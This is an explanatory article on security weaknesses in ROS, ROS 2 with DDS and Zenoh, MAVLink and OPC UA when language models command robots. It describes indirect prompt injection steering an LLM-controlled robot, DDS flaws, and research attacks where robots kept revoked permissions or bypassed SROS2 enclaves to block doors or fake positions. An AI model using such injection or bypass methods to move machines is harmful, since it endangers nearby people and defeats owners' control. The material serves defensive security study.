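# Security weaknesses of robot, drone and industrial control middleware when language models issue the commands

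## How commands reach a robot, drone or factory controller

A robot, drone or factory controller usually runs several programs. In a warehouse robot, one program processes camera images, another estimates the robot's position, and others plan routes and drive the motors, while a person supervises from a screen in another room. Middleware is the communication software that carries data and commands between these programs or between machines. Four systems appear repeatedly in the security literature: ROS, its successor ROS 2 (which normally runs on a standard called DDS), MAVLink for drones, and OPC UA for factories. The designers of most of this software assumed that only trusted people, or programs those people had set up, could send commands. Engineers now also connect large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to the same middleware and let them issue commands.

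### From the screen to the wheels

When an operator presses a button marked "move to zone A" for a warehouse robot that runs ROS 2, the operator's program first looks up "zone A" in a file or database of saved places. In *Nav2 ROS Actions*, a tutorial from the mobile robot maker Clearpath Robotics, the program then turns the place into a goal, a point on the robot's map and the direction the robot should face on arrival. The program sends this goal as an "action", the type of communication ROS uses for longer tasks. During the drive, the robot returns feedback, such as its current position and the distance remaining. At the end, it returns a result, either success or an error code.

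The goal goes to Nav2, an open-source navigation package that more than 300 companies use, according to its developers. Nav2's documentation says the software builds a model of the surroundings from sensor data, computes a path through them, steers around obstacles and works out feasible motor commands. For a robot with two driven wheels, those commands give a speed and a rate of turn for the whole body. Another program, often ros2_control's *diff_drive_controller*, converts them into a speed for each wheel. This controller can limit velocity and acceleration, and it stops the robot automatically when commands stop arriving. Both safety features act on the values and timing of commands, regardless of who wanted the robot to move or why.

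One button press is converted into coordinates, then a body velocity, then wheel speeds, which don't identify the person who pressed the button. The command source is the person or program whose decision a command carries out, and it may differ from the program that transmits the command. In this example, the wheel controller gets its numbers from Nav2, but the command source is the operator.

### What each system does

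ROS (Robot Operating System) is a set of libraries and tools that run on top of an ordinary operating system. A running ROS program is a node. Nodes exchange data over named channels called topics. A node publishes messages to a topic, and every node subscribed to that topic receives them. ROS 2's *Topics* page describes this arrangement as "anonymous" because a subscriber can normally use a message without identifying its publisher, although it can find out. This lets an engineer replace one camera program with another without changing the rest of the robot.

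Nodes in the original ROS found each other through a central directory, but ROS 2 nodes do so directly over the network. ROS 2 handles both discovery and message transport mainly through the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a publish-and-subscribe standard from the Object Management Group, an industry body. Several vendors sell or give away their own versions. According to ROS 2's guide to middleware vendors, the default is eProsima's Fast DDS, and recent releases also include Zenoh, a lighter alternative to DDS. *Implementing a Robot Intrusion Prevention System (RIPS) for ROS 2* (2024) describes ROS 2 as the de facto standard for developing robot applications. DDS is also used outside robotics. Canonical's *Security vulnerabilities on the Data Distribution Service (DDS)* mentions autonomous vehicles, space systems, air traffic management and healthcare devices, so a flaw in DDS can affect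 people who have never installed ROS.

MAVLink is a smaller, more specialised protocol that Lorenz Meier released for drones in early 2009. It connects a drone to its ground control station and also connects the parts on board, such as the autopilot and the camera. ArduPilot's *MAVLink Interface* describes an open-source autopilot that exchanges MAVLink messages with both ground stations and companion computers, which are extra computers on the drone for heavier work. Radio links to drones can be slow and noisy, so the designers kept messages short. By MAVLink's own figures, version 2 adds 12 bytes of overhead to each packet. A drone broadcasts routine data, such as its position, to every listener. Missions, settings and commands are sent to a particular recipient, and lost packets are generally resent. If the warehouse robot were a drone, the ground station would send "move to zone A" to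 it as one of these addressed messages.

The packet layout in MAVLink's *Protocol Overview* includes a number that identifies the sender, a checksum, and (in version 2 only) an optional signature. Only the signature is evidence of where a packet came from. Whoever writes the packet fills in the sender number. The checksum catches damage on the radio link, but it involves no secret, so a person who alters a packet on purpose can compute a new one.

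OPC UA comes from manufacturing. OPC Foundation's *4 Overview* covers sensors, actuators, control systems and the business software above them, up to the cloud. OPC UA runs on ordinary PCs and on programmable logic controllers, the small, rugged computers that operate factory equipment. In its main mode, a server, often on the controller, offers a structured catalogue of values and functions. Client programs read the values, subscribe to changes or call the functions. (The standard calls the catalogue entries "nodes", but they are unrelated to ROS nodes.) OPC Foundation's *Unified Architecture* uses the term "methods" for these functions. For example, an operator's terminal could call a "Move to zone A" method on a transport cart's controller.

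An OPC UA client and server communicate within a session. The server checks the user's identity once, when the session opens, and a secure channel protects the messages that follow. Security was a larger part of OPC UA's original design than of ROS's or MAVLink's. However, the OPC Foundation leaves it to each site's designers and to other standards to determine which security mechanisms a plant must use and when, so two factories running OPC UA can have very different protection.

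### Five kinds of protection

Authentication means checking who sent a message. OPC Foundation's *4.2 Security objectives* allows proof based on something the sender is, has or knows. The warehouse robot might accept "move to zone A" from the dispatcher's terminal, which holds a secret key, and ignore the same command from a visitor's laptop.

Authorisation means checking whether the sender may issue a particular command. For example, the dispatcher may send the robot to zone A, but only a maintenance engineer may raise its speed limit. Some systems only control which clients can connect, while others control individual actions by individual users. A system with excellent authentication but almost no authorisation can identify every sender correctly and still let them all issue almost any command.

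Integrity means the message arrives as the sender wrote it. Without integrity, someone with access to the network could change "zone A" to "zone B" on the way.

Freshness is protection against replay, the reuse of an old message. If somebody records yesterday's order to enter zone A and sends it again today, while a worker is in the aisle, the robot should reject it even though the order is authentic and unaltered. Designers usually use a counter or a timestamp to ensure freshness. The OPC Foundation does not list freshness as a separate objective, but iTeh Standards' *SIST-TP CLC IEC/TR 62541-2:2021* (2021) includes replay alongside spoofing and alteration in its summary of the threat analysis from the OPC UA security model.

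Encryption hides a message's contents, so a competitor with a radio receiver cannot learn where the robots go all day. People often confuse it with message signing, which attaches a cryptographic code showing that a message came from a key holder and that nobody altered it. Signing provides authentication and integrity but leaves the contents readable. According to MathWorks' *MAVLink Support*, the drone protocol MAVLink offers signing but no encryption, so an eavesdropper can read a signed command but cannot forge one. Signing alone does not provide freshness either, because a recording of a signed message still has a valid signature. For that, the signature must also cover a counter or a time.

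ROS 2 gets authentication, encryption and access control from DDS security plugins. According to ROS 2's security documentation, these features are all off by default, so a deployed system may lack them.

### Who the attacker used to be

A threat model states what a system protects, from whom, and which parts its designers assume to be trustworthy. The older model for robots and factories assumes that a trained operator works inside a network the owner controls, that the programs on that network belong to the owner, and that attackers are outside trying to get in. In the ROS forum thread *How susceptible is ros2 to cyber attacks?*, one contributor describes a practice that follows from this model, which is to secure the computers and the network and not worry much about ROS itself. This is one engineer's practice and may not be typical of the field, but it makes sense if every program inside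 really does belong to the owner, because checking each message between them would then take effort and add little protection.

*ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues, 2019), a draft last revised in 2021, divides the software on a robot into trusted components, which the owner or vetted partners built and tested, and non-trusted components from third parties. A trust boundary separates the two, marking a point where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. The draft counts sensors among the ways into a robot. It also describes a robot that follows a moving object using a third party's tracking program, and points out that whoever controls the tracker's position estimates can steer the robot without sending it a motor command. The idea that bad data can produce bad movement is therefore older than language models in robotics. The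 draft also includes a non-human sender, a cloud service that gives the robot commands automatically.

Under the draft, "unallowed actors" should not be able to control the actuators, the parts that produce motion. This requirement divides senders into allowed and unallowed, and a language model that the owner has installed to run the robot is allowed.

### A language model in the operator's place

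With a language model, the operator can type a request instead of pressing a button, such as "take these parts to zone A, and go round if the aisle is blocked". *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, divides what follows into stages. The language model serves as the planning module. It receives the request and data about the surroundings, then splits the job into steps. A translation module turns the steps into instructions the machine can execute. The hardware carries them out, and new sensor data goes back to the model so that it can correct the plan.

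The translation stage often uses a function call. The developer gives the model a list of available functions, such as one that sends the robot to a named place. The model produces structured text that names a function and fills in the values, here "zone A". Ordinary software then runs the function, sometimes through a connector, which is software that lets a language model call a machine's functions. From there the command can follow the existing path through Nav2 to the wheels, without any change to the middleware.

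Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, describe this path in more detail for a ground robot. An authenticated operator submits a task to a server near the robot. A program there, the prompt builder, combines the task with scene descriptions from the cameras, the stored state of the job and the safety rules. The server sends the resulting prompt to a language model in the cloud, which returns a plan. Another program, the orchestrator, matches the plan to the robot's skills and sends commands over a wireless link. The authors draw one trust boundary around the server and another around the robot, and they place the model outside both, as an "untrusted advisor" whose output may be unsafe or wrong. They analysed a design and did not test a working robot, but they found that no independent step in the design checks what the plan means between the user's input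 and the dispatch of commands to the actuators.

That gap matters even without an attack. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a robot behaved differently when told to "pick up" a red ball and to "grab" it. They add that whether an action is safe depends on the situation, since "move forward" is harmless in open space but may be catastrophic near a person. A rule that lets the model call the "move forward" function allows it in both cases.

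When an attacker is involved, the main concern is prompt injection, in which a language model treats text, speech or other content as an instruction although the operator did not give it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's program that asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a sentence telling the model to approve it. This is indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never touches the AI system and only writes something that it will later process. A robot could receive such an instruction through a document, a web page or a sign in front of its camera.

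David C's title makes a comparison with SQL injection, an attack on databases in which a program runs part of a user's input as a command. Programmers can remove the cause of this attack because a database can keep commands and data separate. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can lower the risk by marking some of that text as data and training the model to give it less weight, but David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever eliminate the risk.

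He proposes a different comparison, with the confused deputy, which is a program with legitimate authority that someone misleads into using it on behalf of a person who lacks that authority. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true" story from a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in the directory where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

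Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and its user's, and had no way to keep them apart. Nobody had broken in or forged anything. He proposed replacing file names with "capabilities", tokens that both identify a file and grant access to it, so that the compiler would have to use the user's token for the user's output. This works because a compiler can track who made each request. A language model receives the operator's request and a stranger's sentence in the same text, which is why David C calls it "inherently confusable".

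Suppose text from an outsider gets into the language model's prompt and the robot then heads for zone B. The navigation command comes from the right program, with the right key. Nobody altered it in transit or replayed it, and the program has permission to send the robot there. An audit log would show the correct account. Protecting the robot in this case requires measures that still work when the sender is genuine but someone else may have shaped its decision.

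## ROS and ROS 2 without security switched on

Neither version of ROS checks who sends a command unless an engineer sets up that check. The standard ROS 1 software had no feature for it, so laboratories had to keep strangers off the network. ROS 2 has the necessary features, but they are off by default.

### ROS 1 on the open internet

The robotics company Willow Garage introduced ROS in 2007. Its central directory, the master, listed which nodes published which topics. To receive camera images, a node requested the publisher's address from the master, then connected to the publisher directly. Neither the master nor the publisher required the node to prove its identity.

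*Scanning the Internet for ROS* (DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues, 2018) reports that the designers of ROS deliberately left security out because they had no clear model of the threats and were not security experts. The ROS master trusted every node that connected to it, so a robot's safety depended on the security of its network. Robot makers knew this, so every PR2, an early research robot that ran ROS, shipped with a virtual private network (VPN), which lets only authorised computers connect from outside.

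DeMarinis and colleagues at Brown University scanned about 3.7 billion internet addresses three times between December 2017 and January 2018, looking for ROS masters reachable from the public internet. The scans found 144, 122 and 102 ROS systems in 28 countries, and more than 70% of them had addresses belonging to universities or research institutions. Many were simulators or had nothing attached. Only 19, 13 and 12 looked like real robots with both sensors and moving parts. The team estimated these last figures from topic names because it did not read sensor data or send commands without permission.

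Two of the exposed robots belonged to the Brown team itself. One was a two-armed Baxter robot that the researchers had made reachable from outside for a project. They forgot to close the connection afterwards, and it stayed open for several months. Another exposed robot was Herb2, a mobile robot with arms at the University of Washington, which was online for an important demonstration. With its operators' consent, the Brown team viewed images from its camera, played sounds through the robot and turned its neck. To turn the neck, the team first needed a file from the laboratory that described the command format. The operators said that some neck positions could have damaged the robot.

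The survey showed that strangers could reach these robots but found no sign that any had tried. The team set up a server to detect other people's searches, and it recorded only the team's own scan, although one server is weak evidence. Brown University's *ROS Internet Mapping Project* also reported no known attacks at the time.

The researchers recommended firewalls, isolated networks and VPNs. An add-on called SROS would have let ROS 1 nodes identify each other, but in 2018 its developers still described it as "highly experimental". Rosbridge, a gateway between web applications and ROS, offered encryption, limits on topics and an authorisation check, but all three were off by default.

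ROS 1 is now obsolete, and its maintainers promised no security updates after 31 May 2025. It still made up about a fifth of ROS downloads in September 2024, when ROS 2 accounted for almost 80%.

### How ROS 2 nodes find each other

ROS 2 has no master. According to *About Discovery* in the ROS 2 documentation, a node announces itself to the network when it starts, and other nodes reply with information about themselves. It repeats the announcement periodically so that new nodes can find it. The nodes also exchange lists of the topics they publish and subscribe to, and each topic's data type. When a publisher and a subscriber match, DDS connects them and data flows directly between them.

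By default, ROS 2's discovery search covers every machine on the same subnet, according to the ROS 2 documentation page *Improved Dynamic Discovery*. A subnet is a section of a network whose machines can reach each other without going through a router. In a small warehouse, it might include the robots, the dispatcher's terminal and any laptop on the same wireless network.

With security off, DDS matches nodes by topic, data type and delivery settings, without checking whether a node should be publishing on that topic. If a visitor's laptop running ROS 2 joins the warehouse network and publishes speed commands on the topic that the wheel controller reads, the controller receives them alongside the commands from Nav2. ROS 2 allows several publishers on one topic so that, for example, a route planner and a person with a joystick can drive the same robot. A program that passes on a language model's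 commands can also publish on topics other than the one it was meant to use, even if its developer intended it to use only one.

Each ROS 2 system also has a domain number, and nodes discover only other nodes with the same number. This stops two teams' robots from interfering by accident. ROS2 Tutorial's *Network* warns that the number is not a security measure, because anyone on the network can switch to another number without authentication.

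In *Vulnerability Analysis of Cross-Layer Attacks on ROS 2*, Ryu, Lee and Park of the South Korean institute DGIST examined what an attacker inside the local network could do to ROS 2 Humble running Fast DDS. Discovery messages travel unencrypted and contain the nodes' network addresses. The attacker then targets a mechanism below ROS 2, which the local network uses to match addresses to machines. This mechanism does not authenticate anyone either, so the attacker can get between two nodes and relay their traffic.

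Without SROS2, the tools that turn on ROS 2's security features, the attacker can read and change everything, including commands and sensor readings. With SROS2 on, encryption protects the contents, but the attacker can still study the timing of messages or block them. ROS 2 itself cannot detect the interception. The published measurements cover only delayed and lost messages, so the evidence for blocking is more direct than for altered commands. The harm from blocking depends on the robot. The wheel controller described earlier stops when commands stop arriving, but other parts of a robot may lack this safeguard.

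### Thirteen flaws in DDS products

An attacker may not need to send a valid command if the software that receives messages has a bug. In *A Security Analysis of the Data Distribution Service (DDS) Protocol*, Maggi, Vosseler and colleagues looked for such bugs in six DDS products. The team came from the security companies Trend Micro and TXOne Networks, the robot security company Alias Robotics, and ADLINK, which develops one of the six products. They mainly used fuzzing, which feeds a program many malformed inputs to see which ones make it fail. They reported their findings during 2021 and received 13 CVE numbers, the public identifiers for software vulnerabilities.

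The flaws fall into three classes. The fixes below are those that Maggi and colleagues listed when they published.

| Class of flaw | Products and number of flaws | Possible result | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery replies that an attacker can redirect | Fast DDS, OpenDDS, Connext DDS, CoreDX DDS (one each) | Nodes flood another machine with traffic | Partial mitigation in all four |
| Mishandling of malformed network messages | OpenDDS (two), Gurum DDS (two), Connext DDS (one) | The program crashes or runs out of memory; in some cases the attacker can run code | New versions of OpenDDS and Connext DDS; none for Gurum DDS |
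| Mishandling of malformed configuration files | Connext DDS (two), Cyclone DDS (two) | Memory corruption on the computer that opens the file | New versions of both |

To use a configuration file, an attacker must first get it onto the computer of a developer or a company that assembles robots. The other two classes require only network access.

The discovery flaw comes from the DDS standard itself. A node must reply to the address given in a discovery message, and it has no reliable way to check that the address belongs to the sender. In the team's tests, nodes sent between 2 and 33 times as much data as they received. The worst attacks of this kind on the internet multiply traffic more than 10,000 times, but the networks inside robots and vehicles also have less capacity. Vendors could limit the effect in their own products, but a full fix requires a change to the standard. The optional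 DDS security features leave this part of discovery unprotected.

Alias Robotics' *Improving the security of Data Distribution Service (DDS)* also lists 13 flaws, but it omits the one in CoreDX DDS and includes a third in Gurum DDS, an outdated library for reading configuration files. Maggi and colleagues mention that library in their text but not in their main table.

### What the 643 exposed services were

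The same team spent a month searching the internet for DDS services that answered discovery messages from outside. They found 643, in 34 countries, at about 100 organisations. DDS is not meant to be reachable from the public internet. Almost 63% of the services revealed at least one private address, which identifies a machine inside an organisation's own network. The 202 addresses revealed in total could help an outsider work out how these networks are laid out.

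At least 68 of the services ran outdated DDS software. The true number is probably higher, because most replies did not include a version number. The team did not probe further, since an unexpected message might disturb a machine that controls something physical.

The count of 643 may include systems that are not robots and systems that are protected. DDS has many other uses, and the team believed that one Swedish internet provider was using it to manage broadband equipment. A DDS service also answers discovery messages when its security features are on, so an answer does not prove that a stranger could send it commands. The 2018 ROS survey found fewer systems but collected more information about each one, because an open ROS master sends its list of topics to anyone who requests it.

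### The argument between Alias Robotics and Open Robotics

In 2022 Alias Robotics publicised the 13 flaws as vulnerabilities in ROS 2. According to the trade publication Robotics 24/7, the company said that more than 650 devices were vulnerable and that it had seen the flaws in robots owned by NASA, Huawei and Siemens. It warned of "devastating consequences" if nobody dealt with the flaws.

Open Robotics, the nonprofit that maintained ROS, replied that vendors had already addressed most or all of the flaws and that nobody had documented an attack using them. It said three of the flaws were in OpenDDS, which ROS 2 did not support, and three were in Gurum DDS, which few people used with ROS 2. Four were in Connext DDS, a commercial product that the ROS community could not repair itself. The rest were two flaws in Cyclone DDS, already patched, and the flooding problem in Fast DDS. Katherine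 Scott, a developer advocate at Open Robotics, added that the flaws were in vendors' products and not in the core ROS libraries or the DDS specification.

Víctor Mayoral Vilches, who co-founded Alias Robotics and co-wrote the DDS study, replied that he could still exploit several flaws in ROS 2 Rolling, the version under continuous development. He said some of the proposed fixes did not solve the problem.

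Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Alias Robotics sells a security product for robots and Open Robotics was defending its own software. Open Robotics has the better case on the number of affected robots. A ROS 2 robot normally runs one DDS product, so it cannot have all 13 flaws, and the study's statement that every one of them affects ROS 2 is overstated. The study also seems to count every exposed service as vulnerable in its figure of 650 vulnerable devices. But Scott was wrong about the specification, at least by the study's account, which traces the four discovery flaws to the standard. Two of the Gurum DDS flaws also had no patch when the study came out.

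Even if every vendor had fixed every bug in its product in 2022, a warehouse robot with security off would still have accepted speed commands from a visitor's laptop, because that is how it works without access control. No CVE number covers this, and no update fixes it. The robot's owner has to create keys, decide which nodes may use which topics, and turn security on. The owner also has to keep installing updates, because turning on security doesn't remove bugs from the code that reads incoming messages.

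*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of research on remotely operated four-legged robots, reports that teams often go without the security features partly because of the effort involved. They have to configure the features and manage certificates, the digital documents that prove each node's identity.

### The defaults in the newest release

The newest version of ROS 2, Lyrical Luth, came out in May 2026. According to the ROS 2 Release Team's *ROS 2 Lyrical Luth Released!*, it will be supported until May 2031, so its defaults will matter for years. The default middleware is still Fast DDS, according to the ROS 2 documentation's *Release Lyrical Luth*, and nodes still search the whole subnet for each other.

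According to ROS 2's current documentation, security is still off until someone changes a master setting, even if the right key files are already on the robot. A second setting determines what happens when a node's security files are missing or faulty. By default, the node starts without protection. Only the strict option, "Enforce", prevents it from starting.

The lenient default is convenient during development, when an engineer may want to run a half-configured robot, but it also makes mistakes hard to notice. ROS 2 documentation's *Setting up security* describes a subscriber that starts without its keys while the publisher is protected. The subscriber appears to run but receives nothing, because it cannot decrypt the messages. Someone waiting for the data can at least notice that failure. If the engineer forgets the master setting on every node, the nodes all communicate normally and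 the robot drives as expected, so its behaviour gives no sign that anyone on the network could drive it too.

Engineers can also limit discovery to a single machine, turn it off, or list the machines that a node should look for. These settings reduce how many unknown nodes a node discovers, but they do not authenticate the ones it still discovers.

### What changes with Zenoh

Engineers have to choose Zenoh, the main alternative to DDS in ROS 2, but its default discovery settings are narrower. *Working with Zenoh*, in the ROS 2 documentation, explains that Zenoh nodes do not announce themselves to the whole subnet. They find each other through a program called a router, which is somewhat like the old ROS master, although the nodes can then exchange data directly.

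In April 2025, ROS Index's *rmw_zenoh* described a version that kept discovery and communication within one machine unless an engineer connected its router to another. A visitor's laptop running ROS 2 with default settings would therefore not find the robot's nodes automatically. But the router accepted unencrypted connections on all of the machine's network interfaces, so the default does less to prevent deliberate connections than accidental ones.

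Authentication and encryption are again up to whoever sets up the system. *Security*, part of the Zenoh specification, states that Zenoh adds no encryption or signatures of its own to an unprotected connection. Zenoh relies on TLS, which secures websites, or on a similar protocol underneath. Each node applies its own access rules, and a ROS 2 tool generates the necessary settings from the same keys and policies that SROS2 uses.

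Even when turned on, this protection covers each connection separately. *Zenoh Protocol Security Analysis*, by the security company CENSUS, points out that a router decrypts every message that passes through it and encrypts it again for the next connection. Whoever controls the router can read or change the message. CENSUS suggests that nodes encrypt sensitive data themselves before sending it, which means someone must manage another set of keys.

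*The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (2026), a survey, notes that Zenoh lets engineers apply security only at chosen boundaries, so encryption does not slow down traffic that doesn't need it. Protecting only the link to the outside may be sensible for a robot whose internal programs all come from one trusted team, but it returns to the ROS 1 assumption that every program inside the boundary can be trusted.

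## SROS2, the access controls for ROS 2

SROS2 (Secure ROS 2) is the set of tools that turns on ROS 2's security features. It gives each program on a robot an identity and a list of the topics it may use. Once an engineer has set it up properly, a visitor's laptop on a warehouse network can no longer drive the robot, because the laptop has no credentials that the wheel controller accepts. Most of the published weaknesses involve programs and robots that use credentials they already have to do more than the owner intended.

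### From a certificate authority to an encrypted message

The DDS security standard defines five features. *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration* (Fazzari, 2019) explains that ROS 2 uses three of them: authentication, access control and cryptography. ROS 2 does not use logging or data tagging, because the standard makes both optional and some DDS products lack them.

Setup starts with a certificate authority, a pair of keys that the robot's owner uses to vouch for everything else. The owner signs documents with the private key, and anyone with the matching public certificate can check the signatures. A robot doesn't need the private key to run, so ROS 2's *Understanding the security keystore* suggests that owners can store it offline. Anyone who obtains this key can add participants and rewrite the whole system's permissions.

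The owner then creates enclaves, which are groups of nodes that share credentials. An enclave may cover one program, a whole robot or a fleet. Each enclave gets its own private key and a certificate, signed by the authority, that ties the key to a name. Nodes in the same process have to share an enclave. They also share memory, and White and Arguedas (2020) warn in *ROS 2 Security Enclaves* that code in one of these nodes can use permissions meant only for another.

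Each enclave also needs a permission file, which lists the topics it may publish or subscribe to. The file can also cover actions, such as the navigation goal that sends a robot to zone A. Anything the file does not allow is forbidden. The authority signs the file so that a node cannot widen its own permissions. In an exercise in the ROS 2 documentation, adding a space to the file breaks the signature, and a node in strict mode then fails to start. A separate signed governance file sets rules for the whole network, such as whether to admit nodes without credentials and what to encrypt.

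When two nodes find each other, each proves that it holds the private key for its certificate. They check the signatures on each other's permissions and agree on a shared secret. DDS then encrypts the data between them with AES-GCM, a standard method that also detects any alteration. A node with security on does not communicate with one that has it off.

### A camera, a planner and a motor controller

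A small robot might run three programs, each in its own enclave. The camera node publishes images. The planner computes speed commands from the images and the robot's position. The motor controller turns the wheels and estimates the robot's position from how far the wheels have turned.

| Enclave | May publish | May subscribe to |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Images | Nothing |
| Planner | Speed commands | Images, position |
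| Motor controller | Position | Speed commands |

A real file would also include a few housekeeping topics that every ROS 2 node needs. Otherwise it would look much like the example in ROS 2's *Setting access controls*, which lists a few topics and ends with a default of "DENY". *SROS2*, a 2022 paper by the tools' developers (Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues), gives the drive node of a small TurtleBot3 robot almost the same permissions as the motor controller in the table.

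If an attacker takes over the camera program through a bug, they can send false images but cannot publish a speed command. The false images are still serious because the planner relies on them. If an engineer had used a wildcard, a symbol that matches any name, to let the camera publish on every topic, the attacker could command the wheels directly. Encryption and certificate checks would not prevent this, because the camera's certificate would be genuine. Putting all three nodes in one enclave would have the same result, since the shared file must allow everything that any of them needs.

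White and Fazzari (2019), in *ROS 2 Access Control Policies*, suggest discouraging wildcards in general, partly because ROS 2 translates its names into DDS names, and a pattern written for certain topics may then also match actions. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues are more tolerant of wildcards because in some fleets robots come and go and their topic names change. An engineer can also combine a broad permission with specific refusals, which take priority, but any topic added later is open until someone refuses it.

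SROS2 can draft a policy by recording which topics each node uses on a running robot. The recording is a snapshot, so it easily misses brief events such as a single request to another node. Engineers have to run the robot with the draft policy, see which requests it refuses and add the missing permissions. They also have to check for connections that the robot was using but didn't need, because the draft allows those too.

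### Permissions that were hard to take away

Deng, Xu and colleagues examined whether SROS2 enforces the rules its owner sets in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (2022). They reduced the communication code of ROS 2 to 23 key functions and built a formal model of how these interact. They derived six requirements from the ROS 2 threat model, for example that a node's actual permissions always match those the owner declared. They then looked for violations with a model checker, a program that searches the possible states of a system. They assumed that the owner had configured everything correctly but that an attacker controlled one robot in the fleet.

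Researchers found four weaknesses in all three ROS 2 versions they examined. Their method is designed to report only violations that can occur, and it may miss some.

Two of the weaknesses let a robot keep permissions after they had been revoked. When an owner changed a robot's permissions, SROS2 installed the new file without invalidating the old one, so a malicious robot could keep using the old file, whose signature was still valid. DDS also reads permissions only when a node starts, so a robot could keep its old rights by not restarting the node.

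In a simulated airport, a cleaning robot kept its access to the automatic doors of every zone where it had worked, and closed one to block other robots. On a simulated campus, a robot kept the right to report another robot's position and reported a false one. The central controller planned a route from that position, and the other robot drove into an obstacle.

The team repeated the attacks with three real TurtleBots in a warehouse setting. False positions made a robot crash into walls and other robots when its obstacle avoidance was off. With obstacle avoidance on, the robot avoided the collision, but it stopped and couldn't do its job because the controller's commands conflicted with the robot's sensor readings.

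ROS 2 has offered a partial remedy since its Humble release in 2022. Canonical's *ROS 2 Humble security, a tour of the new and improved features* describes certificate revocation lists, which owners can add to an enclave to name certificates that nodes should no longer trust. A list helps only if the owner revokes the right certificate and gets the list to the other robots. Deng and colleagues reported that the developers had documented a manual procedure at their suggestion, but that no complete, automated solution existed yet. They doubted that anyone could fully patch either revocation problem, because an owner cannot constantly check every robot over an unreliable network.

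The researchers' defence moves the check to the robots that receive the messages. The sender signs each message and encrypts it so that only permitted recipients can read it. Each recipient keeps a list of permitted senders and discards messages from anyone else. A malicious robot gains nothing by refusing an update, because the other robots have the new list.

This protection added about 4 milliseconds to each message. Processor use rose from 42.5% to 62.9% in a navigation task and from 45.2% to 72.3% in an exploration task. The protection does not stop a malicious robot from flooding the others with traffic.

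### Credentials that fit more than one node

*Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems* (Xia, Gao and Shi, ICRA 2025) studies robots that run software from several parties. Such robots are common. Of the 54 open-source ROS 2 projects in the study, 45 used packages from outside developers.

When a program creates a new node, the node should inherit the program's restrictions. Xia and colleagues found that a program could create an unrestricted node by calling functions meant only for ROS 2's internal use or by using its command-line tools. The new node could also take on a different enclave. An enclave is only weakly bound to its owner, because SROS2 accepts any node with a suitable name and the right files. If one robot's credentials leak, another robot can use them.

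The researchers tested this in a simulated office, where a cleaning robot controlled a door that only a delivery robot should have been able to open. The main test bypassed the separation by names and domain numbers, which was never a strong barrier. They report that a similar experiment also bypassed SROS2, but give few details.

A program cannot command protected nodes by starting a new node with security turned off, because the protected nodes will not communicate with it. It needs credentials that cover the relevant topic. The danger therefore depends heavily on which key files each program can read, and it is much greater if the owner lets every program on the robot read every enclave's files.

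Xia and colleagues propose tying each enclave to a specific node. They also suggest denying ordinary packages access to the internal functions and command-line tools, although some legitimate programs use them.

### The bridge to ROS 1

Many projects still combine ROS 1 and ROS 2 packages, connecting them with a bridge that copies messages between topics of the same name. ROS 1 has no access control, so any ROS 1 node can send the bridge a message, which the bridge then publishes in ROS 2 using its own valid permissions. In effect, the bridge is a confused deputy, because it uses its permissions on behalf of senders that SROS2 would have blocked.

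Xia and colleagues demonstrated this with a camera whose ROS 2 topics were protected by SROS2. A node without permission for those topics went through the ROS 1 side to read the camera's images and turn the picture upside down. A stricter permission file for the node would not have prevented this. The owner would have to limit what the bridge relays or stop using ROS 1.

The researchers report that the ROS 2 developers acknowledged the problems with inherited restrictions, weakly bound enclaves and the bridge, and discussed them at a project management meeting. The paper mentions no resulting change to ROS 2.

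### What authorised nodes could still see and send

SROS2 also leaked information about who was communicating with whom. Its default governance file encrypts the data in each message but only signs the outer packet, so details about publishers and subscribers were readable. In a simulated clinic, Deng and colleagues used this to follow the other robots and work out that one was patrolling the nurses' rooms while another made deliveries. Patches existed in 2022, but the developers had not merged them into the main version.

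The fourth weakness Deng and colleagues found was in the permission files. These are plain text, and many in official example projects included the permissions of other nodes, so a robot could learn about the rest of the system by reading its own file. Owners can avoid this by listing only the permissions each enclave needs in its file.

Data can also leave a restricted topic through a node that is allowed to read it. In Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving cars, Xia and colleagues found detailed hardware information on a restricted diagnostics topic and also on a public topic for displaying errors. SROS2 controls access to each topic separately and does not track where data goes after a node reads it.

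Some topics have many legitimate publishers. Several Autoware packages share one topic for the positions of the vehicle and its parts, and any node allowed to publish there can send an estimate that appears to come from another node. In the simulation, false estimates moved the car's calculated position far from its real one. SROS2 had authenticated the nodes but not the individual messages on the topic. Xia and colleagues recommend authenticating each message so that subscribers can reject unexpected senders.

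Finding the culprit afterwards is difficult as well. Deng and colleagues point out that SROS2 keeps no log of messages or function calls.

### Why engineers leave it off

Encryption takes processor time. *Design and Benchmarking of the Data Distribution Service* (2026), a study of farm machinery, measured how much data DDS could deliver when it did not resend lost messages. Encryption cut the maximum throughput by about 74% with one receiver and 62% with two, and signing alone reduced it by about as much. The study cites an earlier test of ROS 2 security that found a 60.1% reduction with larger messages.

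These figures are for a system sending data as fast as it can, and most robots send far less. According to the farm study, encrypted throughput was still high. Deng and colleagues found that SROS2 did not significantly increase processor use on the TurtleBots.

Message size also affects the delay, because each message carries a fixed overhead. *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) found that security increased the average delay for small messages. Throughput hardly changed when DDS sent messages in batches, but a motor controller usually cannot wait for a batch to fill. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* identifies control topics that carry 100 to 1,000 messages a second as the critical case. At the top of that range, a new command is due every millisecond. The delay therefore needs measuring on a fast walking robot, but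 it is probably a weak reason to leave security off on a slow warehouse robot.

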